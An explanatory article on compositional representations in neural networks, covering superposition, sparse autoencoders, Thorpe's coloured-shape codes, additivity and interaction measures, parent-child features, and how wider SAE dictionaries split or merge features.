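# Compositional representations in neural networks: whether broad and specific features combine to cover the data

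## Features, dictionaries and two ways to encode a coloured shape

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into long lists of numbers as it computes its output. Each number is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how trained networks compute their outputs, and they want to know which properties of the input these numbers represent. A representation is compositional if it has separate features for separate properties and combines them to describe an input. For example, a language model might represent a comma in a physics paper as the sum of a feature for punctuation, a feature for commas and a feature for physics text. It might instead have a single feature for commas in physics papers, unrelated to its feature for commas in novels. Both schemes can carry the same information, but the compositional one gives a person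 trying to understand the network far fewer features to learn.

### Activations, features and superposition

The activations of one layer form a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the usual picture makes each feature a direction in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe the activation vector of an input with several features as a weighted sum:

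x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature and a₁ is how strongly it is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen", as though gender had its own direction. Images give similar results. In an example from *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), the representation of an elephant plus that of a pink ball is close to that of a picture with both in it. The features may be complicated functions of the input, since only the last step, from features to activation vector, has to be a sum.

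This picture has known exceptions. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reports that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than a single direction. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* finds considerable evidence that networks represent many features as directions, but calls the claim that they represent all or nearly all features this way much more speculative. Most work on broad and specific features needs only the weaker claim, at least for the features it examines.

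A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so it could represent at most 512 features if each needed its own. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference. If the directions of two features overlap by a tenth, then whenever one is present at strength 1, the other reads as 0.1 even if it is absent. If both features are rare, they seldom occur together, and a nonlinear unit can treat small readings as zero, so the network gains more from the extra features than it loses to interference.

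Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. With five features, two dimensions and every feature usually present, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it stored more of them. In a larger version, with twenty features and five dimensions, the additional features first appeared in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. A unit that replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU) can tell such a pair apart as long as the two do not occur together. The researchers warn that it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

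Superposition would also explain why individual neurons are often hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If features lie along overlapping directions spread over many neurons, a single neuron will respond to several features, and examining neurons one at a time will not identify them.

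### Sparse autoencoders

To find the directions, researchers train a second, much simpler network on the activations of the first, which they leave unchanged. This second network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rebuilds each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector b_enc and applies σ, usually a ReLU, so that every entry of f is zero or positive. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the SAE. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, which are the columns of W_dec, each in proportion to its entry in f. The result x̂ should be close to x. Training minimises

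L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent activations (the L1 norm) times a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues fix every decoder direction at length one. Without some limit on their length, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent activations on each input.

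The dictionary is the full set of latents, and its width is the number of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They used a dictionary of 4,096 latents for most of their analysis.

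In general, 4,096 values cannot be recovered from 512 numbers, because infinitely many combinations of 4,096 directions add up to the same vector. Requiring sparsity narrows the choice. An SAE therefore returns a description that scores well on its loss, but the loss does not measure whether the network computes with the same pieces. Many papers call an SAE's units "features", while the term "latent" leaves open whether a unit matches a feature of the network. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) says that SAEs often yield meaningful features of language models but that their efficacy remains debated.

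Latents come out of training without names, so researchers usually interpret one by looking up the inputs that activate it most and asking what they have in common. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this method and a second one, which is to change the network's activations along the latent's decoder direction and watch the effect on the output. Looking only at the strongest examples can mislead. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Only 25% of the tokens were Arabic script where the latent was barely active, compared with 98% at activations above 5. A person who saw only the top of this range would think the latent more specific to Arabic script than it is. For that reason, when Bricken and colleagues scored latents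 by hand, they sampled evenly from eleven bands of activation strength. This matters particularly for broad features, since a latent labelled "punctuation" may fit that label on its twenty strongest examples and fit it less well on the rest.

### Thorpe's coloured shapes

The contrast between separate properties and whole combinations predates SAEs. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described several codes by which a handful of neurons could represent coloured shapes. Olah (2023) returned to these codes in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, to clarify how superposition relates to composition. The example has sixteen items, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes, and each neuron is either on or off.

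In the local code, each of the sixteen combinations has its own neuron, so one neuron stands for blue squares and another for blue circles. In their chapter *Distributed Representations*, which shares its title with Olah's note, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call using one computing element for each entity the most straightforward scheme. Neuroscientists call the extreme form of this code the grandmother cell, a neuron that stands only for one's grandmother. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the idea began as a joke.

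The local code is wasteful but very flexible. A later linear unit, which fires if a weighted sum of the neurons passes a threshold, can pick out any set of items by giving the wanted neurons a weight of one and the others zero. The code can also show a red circle and a blue square at the same time without confusion. However, what a later unit learns about the blue-square neuron does not carry over to the blue-circle neuron. The comparison of coding schemes in Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* lists generalisation for local codes as "none".

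Olah warns that a linear probe can detect a property in the local code even when the code has no feature for it. A linear probe, a common tool for finding features, is a linear unit trained to predict a property from the activations. A probe trained to detect "red" will succeed perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red things, but the grouping comes from the probe, because the code has only four separate features that share a colour and none for red itself. Similarly, a probe could detect punctuation perfectly in a language model whether the model had a punctuation feature or only a separate feature for each mark, so its success is not evidence of a broad feature.

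Thorpe's "semi-local" code, which Olah calls compositional, gives each colour and each shape its own neuron. Eight neurons then cover the sixteen items, and a blue square turns on two of them. The gap between this code and the local code grows with the number of attributes and values. Ten colours and ten shapes need twenty neurons here and a hundred in the local code. A linear unit can read out blue things from the "blue" neuron and squares from the "square" neuron. It can also pick out only blue squares, with a weight of one on each of the two neurons and a threshold of one and a half. Because the code can describe combinations that never occurred before, it helps with compositional generalisation, which *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) defines as the ability to handle new combinations of known elements.

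The compositional code has two drawbacks. First, a single unit reading from it cannot pick out every set of coloured shapes. Olah's example is a unit that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. Write b, w, c and t for the unit's weights on black, white, circle and triangle. Then b + c and w + t must both be above the threshold, while b + t and w + c must both be at or below it. Each pair of sums adds up to b + w + c + t, so this total would have to be above twice the threshold for the first pair and at or below it for the second. No choice of weights can do both. Second, the code cannot distinguish some scenes with two objects. A red circle beside a blue square turns on red, blue, circle and square, and so does a red square beside a blue circle. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) surveys the open problem of how networks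 keep track of which property belongs to which object, or whether they combine feature vectors for such relations at all.

A dense code needs only four neurons, since four on-off values have sixteen patterns and each item can have its own. No neuron stands for anything a person could name, and a linear unit cannot in general select a colour or a shape. Olah argues that codes can vary in two independent ways, in whether their features compose and in whether they overlap. He therefore rejects ordering the codes from local to compositional to dense, even though each uses fewer neurons than the last. On his account, the features of the dense code are whole combinations, as in the local code, but superposition packs them into fewer neurons.

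Olah supports this by counting patterns. A group of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can be at most m. If only one feature occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 2ᵐ features. Composition and superposition therefore compete for the same patterns. Földiák's table gives dense codes both very high capacity and good generalisation. Olah thinks descriptions like this conflate composition, which provides the generalisation, with superposition, which provides the extra capacity, even though more of one leaves less room for the other.

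The competition is weaker when features seldom occur together. Eight neurons can form 256 on-off patterns, but the compositional code uses only sixteen of them, since nothing in the set is both blue and red. Thorpe's "semi-distributed" code therefore needs fewer than eight neurons. It keeps the colour features and the shape features, but the colours share neurons with one another, and so do the shapes. In Olah's notation, green is A + B and square is D + E, where the letters are neurons. A unit that adds A and B and fires only when both are on detects green, although neither neuron represents green by itself. Of the four codes, this mixed one is closest to what researchers hope an SAE will find in a language model, which is composable features that are each a direction spread over several neurons.

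### Two ways for features to combine

Colour and shape are independent attributes. Knowing that something is blue doesn't determine its shape, and every pairing can occur. Many proposed decompositions of language are of this type. For example, in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers the suggestion that the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader.

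Punctuation and comma combine differently from blue and square, because every comma is a punctuation mark. Punctuation is the parent feature here and comma is the child. A network could represent a comma as a punctuation direction plus a second direction for whatever distinguishes commas from other marks. It could also use a single comma direction and leave out punctuation without losing information, whereas leaving "blue" out of the code for a blue square would lose the colour. This redundancy matters under a sparsity penalty, because a parent latent that fires alongside its child increases the penalty. In practice, parent latents sometimes fail to fire on inputs where the child is present, which researchers call absorption.

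A broad feature is present on many varied inputs and a specific feature on a narrow set, but a broad feature need not be the parent of every specific feature that appears with it. For example, "physics text" is broader than "comma", but physics papers contain many words that are not commas, and most commas appear in other text, so the two features are independent, like blue and square.

Real dictionaries contain both relations. Bricken and colleagues found many latents for a kind of context, such as DNA sequences, and many for one token in one context, such as "the" in mathematical text. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. A latent for "the" in mathematical text is a child of two broader features, the word "the" and mathematical text, which are independent of each other. So it looks like a cell in Thorpe's local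 code, with words in place of colours and subjects in place of shapes.

It is harder to say whether the network itself uses a local code there. Suppose that its activation for a blue square is exactly the sum of a blue vector and a square vector, and likewise for the other fifteen items. A dictionary of eight latents, one for each colour and shape, rebuilds all sixteen activations without error at an L0 of 2. A dictionary of sixteen latents, one for each combination, does the same at an L0 of 1. Squared error is zero for both, so choosing the dictionary with fewer active latents favours the local code, even though the network added two vectors each time. A wide dictionary can likewise replace one broad latent with several narrow ones without any change in the network, which researchers call feature splitting.

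A comma whose activation splits neatly into a punctuation part and a comma part is encouraging, but a person can find such an example by looking for it. To show that broad and specific features together describe a network's inputs, researchers need to measure how often unselected inputs split this way and how much of their activation the two parts account for. They also need to show that later layers respond to the broad part itself, because a probe or a dictionary can produce a "punctuation" direction even if the network never had one.

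## When a set of features counts as compositional

A definition of compositionality is useful only if some networks would fail it. The simplest definition applies to combinations of attributes, such as colour and shape, and requires the vector for each combination to be the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) calls such a collection of vectors decomposable. Other definitions allow different rules of combination, or concern which inputs activate each feature rather than how the vectors add up, so the same network can meet one definition and fail another.

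### Sums and interactions

Write v(i, j) for the network's average activation vector on inputs with colour i and shape j. Every table of such vectors has the form

v(i, j) = m + cᵢ + sⱼ + Iᵢⱼ

Here m is the mean of all the cells, cᵢ is the mean of row i minus m, and sⱼ is the mean of column j minus m. The remainder, Iᵢⱼ, is the interaction, and a code is exactly additive if the interaction is zero in every cell. Trager and colleagues prove that these averages give the closest additive fit to any table, measured by squared error. Subtracting m also makes the vector for each colour and shape unique. Otherwise, one could add any vector to all the colours and subtract it from all the shapes without changing any of the sums. The centred vector for "blue" describes blue only relative to the other colours in the table.

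The following table gives one coordinate of such vectors for nine invented combinations, with the interaction in brackets.

| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 11 (−2) | 25 (+4) | 12 (−2) |
| red | 7 (+1) | 12 (−2) | 8 (+1) |
| green | 6 (+1) | 11 (−2) | 7 (+1) |

The mean is 11. The colour effects are +5, −2 and −3, and the shape effects are −3, +5 and −2. For blue squares the additive part is 11 + 5 + 5 = 21, which leaves an interaction of 4. Over the nine cells, the squared colour effects sum to 114, the squared shape effects to 114 and the squared interactions to 36. The interaction's share of the variance is therefore 36/264, or about 14%. The calculation is the same for whole vectors, with squared lengths in place of squares. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026)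 report R², which is one minus this share. In this example R² is 0.86.

In an additive table, the difference between two cells depends only on the components in which they differ. Changing a circle into a square adds the same vector whether the object is blue or red, so three cells predict a fourth:

v(blue, square) ≈ v(blue, circle) + v(red, square) − v(red, circle)

The right-hand side is 11 + 12 − 7 = 16, but the table has 25. The whole table would be additive if that cell held 16, so the code is additive with one exception. The averages spread this exception over all nine cells, whereas the held-out prediction shows its full size. However, the prediction depends on which cells are used to make it. For red circle, using the green and triangle cells gives the correct value of 7 (8 + 6 − 7), but using the cells that include blue square gives −2 (12 + 11 − 25). *Predicting Unseen Scientific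 Interactions* (2026) avoids this dependence on a reference cell by using functional ANOVA, a general form of the averaging above.

Both tests need a baseline. Suppose three colours and three shapes give nine combinations, whose vectors are mutually perpendicular and equal in length, as in a local code. The vectors for blue squares and blue circles then have no component in common, yet the colour and shape averages still account for half the variance. With a colours and b shapes, the interaction accounts for (a − 1)(b − 1)/(ab − 1) of the variance in such a code, or 50% in a three-by-three table and 82% in a ten-by-ten one. An R² of 0.5 in a small table is therefore no evidence of composition, and the R² of 0.4 to 0.6 that Uselis and colleagues found in image models should be compared with their random baseline of 0.12 to 0.42. The held-out prediction is a stricter test, because in this code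 the predicted vector for blue squares is perpendicular to the true one.

In natural data, some combinations are more common than others. If most blue things are square, some of the variance could be attributed to either colour or shape. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) therefore reports both the variance each attribute explains alone and the variance it explains after all the others. Balanced data can mislead too. The interactions for each colour sum to zero across shapes, so averaging over shapes gives a clean colour direction however large the interactions are. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) derives this cancellation for a two-by-two table. So finding a "punctuation" direction by averaging over many contexts doesn't show that punctuation contributes the same vector in each of them.

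Language has exceptions to additivity. Trager and colleagues combine "a blue", "a red" and "a green" with "bike" and "house", and note that "a green house" has a meaning of its own. There is still a theoretical reason to expect additivity in some networks. Uselis and colleagues consider linear classifiers, one for each concept, that learn from some combinations and must handle all of them. They prove that the vectors must be additive, with colour differences perpendicular to shape differences, if three conditions hold: each concept has two values, the classifiers come from gradient descent on the standard cross-entropy loss, and every permitted training set leads to the same predicted probabilities. They describe the last condition, which is demanding, as an idealisation.

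Even when the vectors add exactly, their effects on the output may not, because later layers are nonlinear. For example, a later unit that fires only for blue squares does not respond to "blue" or "square" alone. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure this interaction. For each prompt, they take the sixteen most active latents of an SAE, remove random subsets of their contributions from the activation, and record the change in a model output. They then fit the best sum of sixteen individual effects to these changes. The SAE additivity residual is the share of the variation that this sum does not explain. It would be one third for the blue-square unit, even though the vectors add exactly. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the residual was lower for the SAE's own latents than for random rotations of them within the same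 space.

### Other rules of combination

Addition is only one possible rule. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposes a test, the tree reconstruction error, that allows others. It requires a known analysis of every input into parts, such as ⟨blue, square⟩, and the parts may themselves have parts, as in a parse tree. The researcher chooses a rule for combining two representations and a distance δ between representations. An optimiser then looks for representations of "blue", "green", "square" and "triangle" that, combined by the rule, come as close as possible to what the network produces. The error is the average distance that remains:

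TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the network's representation of input x, f̂(x) is the representation built from parts, and n is the number of inputs. The network never has to represent "blue" by itself, because the optimiser estimates that part from the combinations. The error is zero on every input exactly when the rule holds for every input.

With addition as the rule and squared distance as δ, the tree reconstruction error is the mean squared interaction, which is 36/9 = 4 in the table above. A code that isn't compositional under addition can be compositional under another rule. If each entry in a table is a number for the colour times a number for the shape, the table has an interaction under addition but no error under multiplication. The representations also need not be vectors. Andreas describes a model that represents coloured shapes as strings of letters, where "xx" roughly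 means blue and "bb" triangle. The rule is to join the strings.

Researchers have to commit to a restricted family of combination rules in advance. As Andreas points out, if each input has its own analysis and any rule is allowed, one can define the combination of "blue" and "square" as whatever the network produces for blue squares, and every code then counts as compositional, including a local one. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) also restricts the parts, by using a language model's own vectors for the two halves of a phrase and fitting only the rule that joins them. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) supplies a chance baseline by comparing the error for real attributes with the error for randomly assigned ones.

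All of these tests need a person to name the parts first. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, define the parts through the representation itself. They consider the shortest computer program that outputs all the activation vectors, Z. They assume that this program writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each input, turns each sentence into a vector by some rule, and corrects the errors that remain. Writing W for the sentences and K for the length of the shortest program (its Kolmogorov complexity), they define compositionality as

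C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

The numerator is the length of the whole program, which specifies the language, the sentences, the rule and the corrections. The denominator is the length of only the rule and the corrections. The ratio is high if the representation can express many different things but a short rule can still rebuild it accurately from the sentences.

A local code scores low because its rule is a lookup table with an entry for every combination. With a vocabulary of V symbols and sentences of M symbols, that table has Vᴹ entries, while a rule that gives each symbol its own vector and joins them needs only V. A network that gives every input the same vector also scores low, although it trivially meets the additive definition and has a tree reconstruction error of zero. A code can score high even if nobody has named its parts, or if its rule is short but not one a researcher would think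 to try. The more a code's parts depend on context, the lower it scores, just as idioms make a largely compositional language somewhat less so.

The definition also penalizes redundant parents less than an SAE's sparsity penalty does. If "punctuation" always accompanies "comma", an efficient language needs no extra bits to encode "punctuation", because "comma" implies it. However, nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Elmoznino and colleagues sketch a way to estimate C(Z) but do not carry it out. Their measurements on trained models use a version of the definition in which the sentences are given, so it is unclear how well the full definition would work on a real network's activations.

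### When one feature contains another

Punctuation and commas cannot be arranged in a table the way colours and shapes can, because every comma is a punctuation mark. The additive equation is always true for them, since any network's vector for commas equals its average vector for punctuation marks plus some remainder. A definition for parent and child features therefore needs a different criterion, usually the set of inputs on which each feature fires.

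Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. A latent with a ReLU fires when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so its set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The set for a child concept, such as commas, lies inside the set for its parent, punctuation. A dictionary preserves this relation if the comma latent fires only on inputs where the punctuation latent also fires. Absorption means that some commas are missing from the punctuation latent's set. Zhang and colleagues matched nested groups of tokens, such as those beginning with "st" and those beginning with "s", to latents in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, and strict containment held in only 0.8% of 58,104 pairs.

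Containment and addition can each hold without the other. Containment depends on the encoder, which determines where a latent fires, while addition concerns the network's vectors and the decoder directions used to reconstruct them.

Suppose a network represents commas, semicolons and colons with three perpendicular vectors of length one, and ordinary words with the zero vector. A latent that sums a token's dot products with the three vectors, and fires when the total exceeds one half, will fire on every mark, so its set contains the comma latent's set. But the marks have no common direction. If a researcher averaged the semicolon and colon vectors to get a "punctuation" direction, it would be perpendicular to the comma vector. Predicting a held-out child from its siblings, the counterpart to predicting a held-out cell, can therefore fail even when the parent's set contains the child's.

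Now suppose the network does add directions, so that a comma is p + c and a semicolon is p + s, where p, c and s are perpendicular and have length one. An SAE could have a parent latent that reads along p − c and writes p, a comma latent that reads c and writes p + c, and a semicolon latent that reads and writes s. On a semicolon, the parent and semicolon latents together rebuild p + s. On a comma, the parent reads 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays off, and the comma latent rebuilds p + c by itself. The reconstruction is perfect and the network is compositional, but the dictionary violates containment because the comma latent is active without its parent. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that good reconstruction does not establish which inputs belong to a latent.

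Nested firing can also arise where the data have no hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues experimented with overlapping clusters of points in two dimensions, none of which was the parent of another. For each cluster, they took the region where all the latents covering it fire together. An inner cluster's region also covered 92–95% of the neighbouring clusters further out, while an outer cluster's region covered 70–73% of its neighbours further in. The apparent hierarchy came from the positions of the boundaries. Attributing a tree of nested latents to the network therefore also requires evidence from the vectors or from the effects on later layers.

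### How many combinations fit

Separate features that combine freely also use more of a network's capacity. Olah calculates that twenty on-off units, which have 1,048,576 possible patterns, can represent either twenty features that combine freely or about a million that never occur together.

Between these extremes, by the same count, twenty units can represent up to 184 features if at most three can be present at once, and up to 1,447 if at most two can. For any fixed limit on how many features occur together, the number that fit still grows exponentially with the number of units. Olah connects this to compressed sensing, the study of when a sparse list of numbers can be recovered from a few measurements. These counts are upper limits, though, and reading so many features back requires a nonlinear step. For linear classifiers on real-valued vectors, Uselis and colleagues prove a bound like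 the one for free combination. If k concepts can take their values in every combination, the vectors need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has.

Parent features add almost nothing to the number of patterns. The punctuation feature is always present when the comma feature is, so the two form one pattern, just as the comma feature would alone. Independent features multiply the patterns. With a thousand kinds of token and fifty subjects, a network must distinguish 50,000 combinations. That takes at least sixteen on-off units, while a compositional description needs 1,050 features, two of which are present at a time. The tension between composition and superposition therefore concerns independent features, such as comma and physics text, much more than parent-child pairs, such as punctuation and comma.

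### What a sum cannot express

Suppose a network represents a scene with two objects by adding the objects' vectors. If the code for each object is additive, the network cannot distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a blue circle and a red square. Thorpe's compositional code has the same weakness. In the table of colours and shapes, setting the blue-square cell to 16 makes the code additive, and both scenes then sum to 23. With the actual value of 25, the first scene sums to 32 and the second still sums to 23. Only the interaction between colour and shape distinguishes the two scenes here, although the additive definition counts that interaction against a code.

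Linking each property to its object is called binding, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, the survey by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, describes several ways in which a network might do it. One is to transform each vector according to its role before adding:

r = Ax + By

Here x and y are the vectors for the first and second object, and A and B are fixed matrices. With a red circle first and a blue square second, the sum r contains A·red, A·circle, B·blue and B·square. Exchanging the shapes replaces A·circle with A·square and B·square with B·circle, so the two scenes now have different vectors. If the matrices are random and the original features are nearly perpendicular, the transformed features are too, and a later layer can check whether the first object is red by comparing r with A·red. A language model's attention layers do something similar when they multiply information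 from one token by a matrix and add the result to another token.

This code is additive if "red in the first object" and "red in the second object" count as separate features, but not if "red" must be a single feature. An SAE would probably find the separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features and warn that an echo may predict a behaviour without being the right direction for changing it. In their hypothetical example, an attention layer applies a transformation A to each token and adds the result to the next token. A probe trained only on harmless function words might learn the direction A·toxic, which indicates that the previous word was toxic. Subtracting that direction would not remove the current word's own toxicity, which may matter more for what the model writes next.

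Binding may also work by reference. A token can carry the position of another token, like a pointer in a computer program, or two tokens can carry the same identifying vector to mark that they belong together. Experiments on language models have found signs of both. The identifying vector can be effectively random from one text to the next, as long as it matches on the tokens that belong together. Looking up the inputs that most activate a latent would then reveal nothing, because the information is in the match between two tokens.

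Another proposal is to multiply the two vectors instead of adding them. The outer product xyᵀ contains every entry of x times every entry of y, and a projection reduces it to the original size. If each object uses m features, the result can use up to m² product features, one for each pair. Many of these would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a network with features for "inspiring" and "architecture" whose combined feature hardly ever occurs in the data. They call their arguments conjectural, and one study that looked for such mechanisms in the image model CLIP had largely negative results.

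Bricken and colleagues found latents for "the" in mathematical text, and product features would look much the same. Such a latent therefore has at least two possible explanations. The network may add a vector for "the" to a vector for mathematics, with the SAE merging the two into one latent, or it may multiply the two features and so have a separate direction for the pair. Held-out prediction on the network's own activations can help distinguish these. If the network adds, its vector for "the" in mathematics should be predictable from its vectors for "the" in novels, "of" in mathematics and "of" in novels. If it multiplies, that prediction will generally be wrong.

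## How larger dictionaries split broad features and merge independent ones

A latent for "the" in mathematical text may exist because of the network or because of the SAE. One way to tell which is to train dictionaries of several widths on the same activations. The network is the same in every run, so any difference between the dictionaries comes from the SAEs.

### Base64 and technical text

The original example of feature splitting comes from Bricken and colleagues, who compared dictionaries of different widths on their one-layer language model. At width 512, a single latent seemed to fire on every token of base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. At width 4,096, three base64 latents together covered about the same tokens, and at 16,384 there were many more.

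Of the three latents at width 4,096, one fired mostly on letters and one mostly on digits. These two promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits, probably because the tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token seldom follows another. The researchers saw no obvious rule for the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. The examples that activated it most strongly all contained base64 that decodes to ordinary ASCII text, while none of the strongest examples for the other two did.

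The narrowest dictionary had three latents for technical writing. The wider dictionaries had separate latents for more topics, and for "the" and "a". Bricken and colleagues linked latents across dictionaries when their activations had a cosine similarity above roughly 0.4 on the tokens where one of the two fired. Some latents in a wider dictionary were linked to several in a narrower one, so latents merged as well as split, and the links did not form a tree.

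The finer latents also had different effects on the model's predictions. The narrow dictionary's latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a latent for "the" in machine learning text promoted "dataset" and "classifier". The finer distinctions therefore matter to the output, but the network may not have a separate feature for each. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the token scores is close to linear in its decoder direction, so if the network added a "the" vector to a machine learning vector, a latent pointing along the sum would also promote "dataset".

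Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an SAE of unlimited width would find an idealised set of features. Many of these features would form tight clusters with similar directions and effects, and a narrow dictionary would summarise each cluster with one latent. They use this to explain some odd latents at width 512 that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The network could get the same effect from the token itself, so using neurons to represent it would add little. In wider dictionaries, many latents for "P" in different contexts replaced the single one. If the conjecture is right, the choice of width matters little, since every dictionary shows the same features at some resolution.

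### Why sparsity favours merged latents

Another explanation is that a wide dictionary has room for a latent for each combination of features. As with Thorpe's sixteen items, using one latent for each coloured shape halves L0 compared with using separate latents for colours and shapes, even if the network represents a coloured shape by adding its colour and shape features.

The L1 penalty also favours merged latents. Suppose the network's colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length one. For a blue square, the separate latents each have an activation of 1, so their sum is 2. A merged latent with the unit-length decoder direction (blue + square)/√2 reconstructs the same vector, blue + square, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the merged latent's penalty is 29% lower. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is c, the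 merged latent's activation is √(2 + 2c), so the reduction is zero when the directions coincide and grows as the angle widens.

What limits merging is the number of combinations. With k attributes of n values each, separate latents number kn and fully merged latents nᵏ:

| Attributes | Values of each | Separate latents | Merged latents | L1 cost, separate | L1 cost, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
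| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 100,000 | 5 | 2.24 |

A dictionary can also keep the separate latents and add merged ones for only the most common combinations. Adding a latent for a pair that occurs on a fraction p of inputs lowers the average L1 penalty by (2 − √2)p, or about 0.59p. With ten equally common colours and ten equally common shapes, each pair occurs on 1% of inputs, so a merged latent reduces the penalty only slightly. In text, some pairs are far more common than others, and merged latents for those pairs reduce it more.

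Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, points out that these merged latents can take the place of latents for rare features. His example has three features, of which the first two are common and often occur together, and an SAE with three latents. Ideally, the SAE would learn one latent for each feature, but it may instead learn one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together, leaving none for the third. The merged latent makes the representation sparser only if the encoder also switches off the other two latents when both features are present.

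The penalty determines how rare the third feature must be for merging to lower the total loss. If the feature occurs with strength 1 on a share q of inputs, leaving it out adds q to the squared error and reduces the penalty by λq. The merged latent reduces the penalty by 0.59λp. At λ = 0.1, merging saves 0.059p and leaving out the third feature adds a net 0.9q, so the pair must be at least about fifteen times as common as the third feature. This condition is easy to meet in language, where the frequencies of words and topics differ by factors of thousands. A lower λ makes merging less attractive, but Till doubts that any value gives a sparse description without merged latents.

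A fourth latent would let the SAE represent the third feature if the first two always occurred in the same proportion. If the proportion varies, the SAE may use the extra latent for a second mixture of the first two features. On this view, the many latents for "the" in different contexts are sums of a "the" feature and a topic feature, and widening the dictionary adds combinations of three features, such as "the", mathematics and topology. Bricken and colleagues saw the narrow dictionary as a summary of many specific features in the network. Till interprets the same observations as a sign that the network has a few general features, which the wide dictionary combines into many latents.

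He proposed adding a penalty on the cosine similarities between latent directions, because merged latents with a shared component point in similar directions. A reader tried a version of this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose from about 17 to 18. Both changes were small, but the trial did not show whether the new latents matched the network's features any better.

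### Merging where the true features are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare learned features with, so in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built a small network whose features they chose themselves. The data had two sets of two features, which we can think of as colors (blue or red) and shapes (circle or square). Every input had one feature from each set, and all four pairs were equally common. The network compressed the four features into two dimensions. After training, it stored blue and red in opposite directions along one axis, and circle and square in opposite directions along the other.

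The researchers then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations. When the two features in an input always had the same strength, the best of five SAEs learned the four pairs instead of the four features. Only one of the five learned any of the true features. Changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty did not reliably help. To the researchers' surprise, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly when the strengths varied independently.

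The pairs can still have a lower sparsity penalty when strengths vary. For a colour of strength a and a shape of strength b, the penalty is a + b with the true directions and √2 times the larger strength with the four diagonal directions. If both strengths are uniform between zero and one, these penalties average 1 and 0.94. The diagonal directions therefore lower the average penalty by only 6%, compared with 29% when the strengths are equal.

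Anders and colleagues tested two versions of Till's penalty. The first used the average cosine and changed nothing, because the merged directions are the true directions rotated by 45 degrees and have the same angles between them. The second used absolute cosines and gave either the same result or a worse one in which some latents collapsed onto the same direction.

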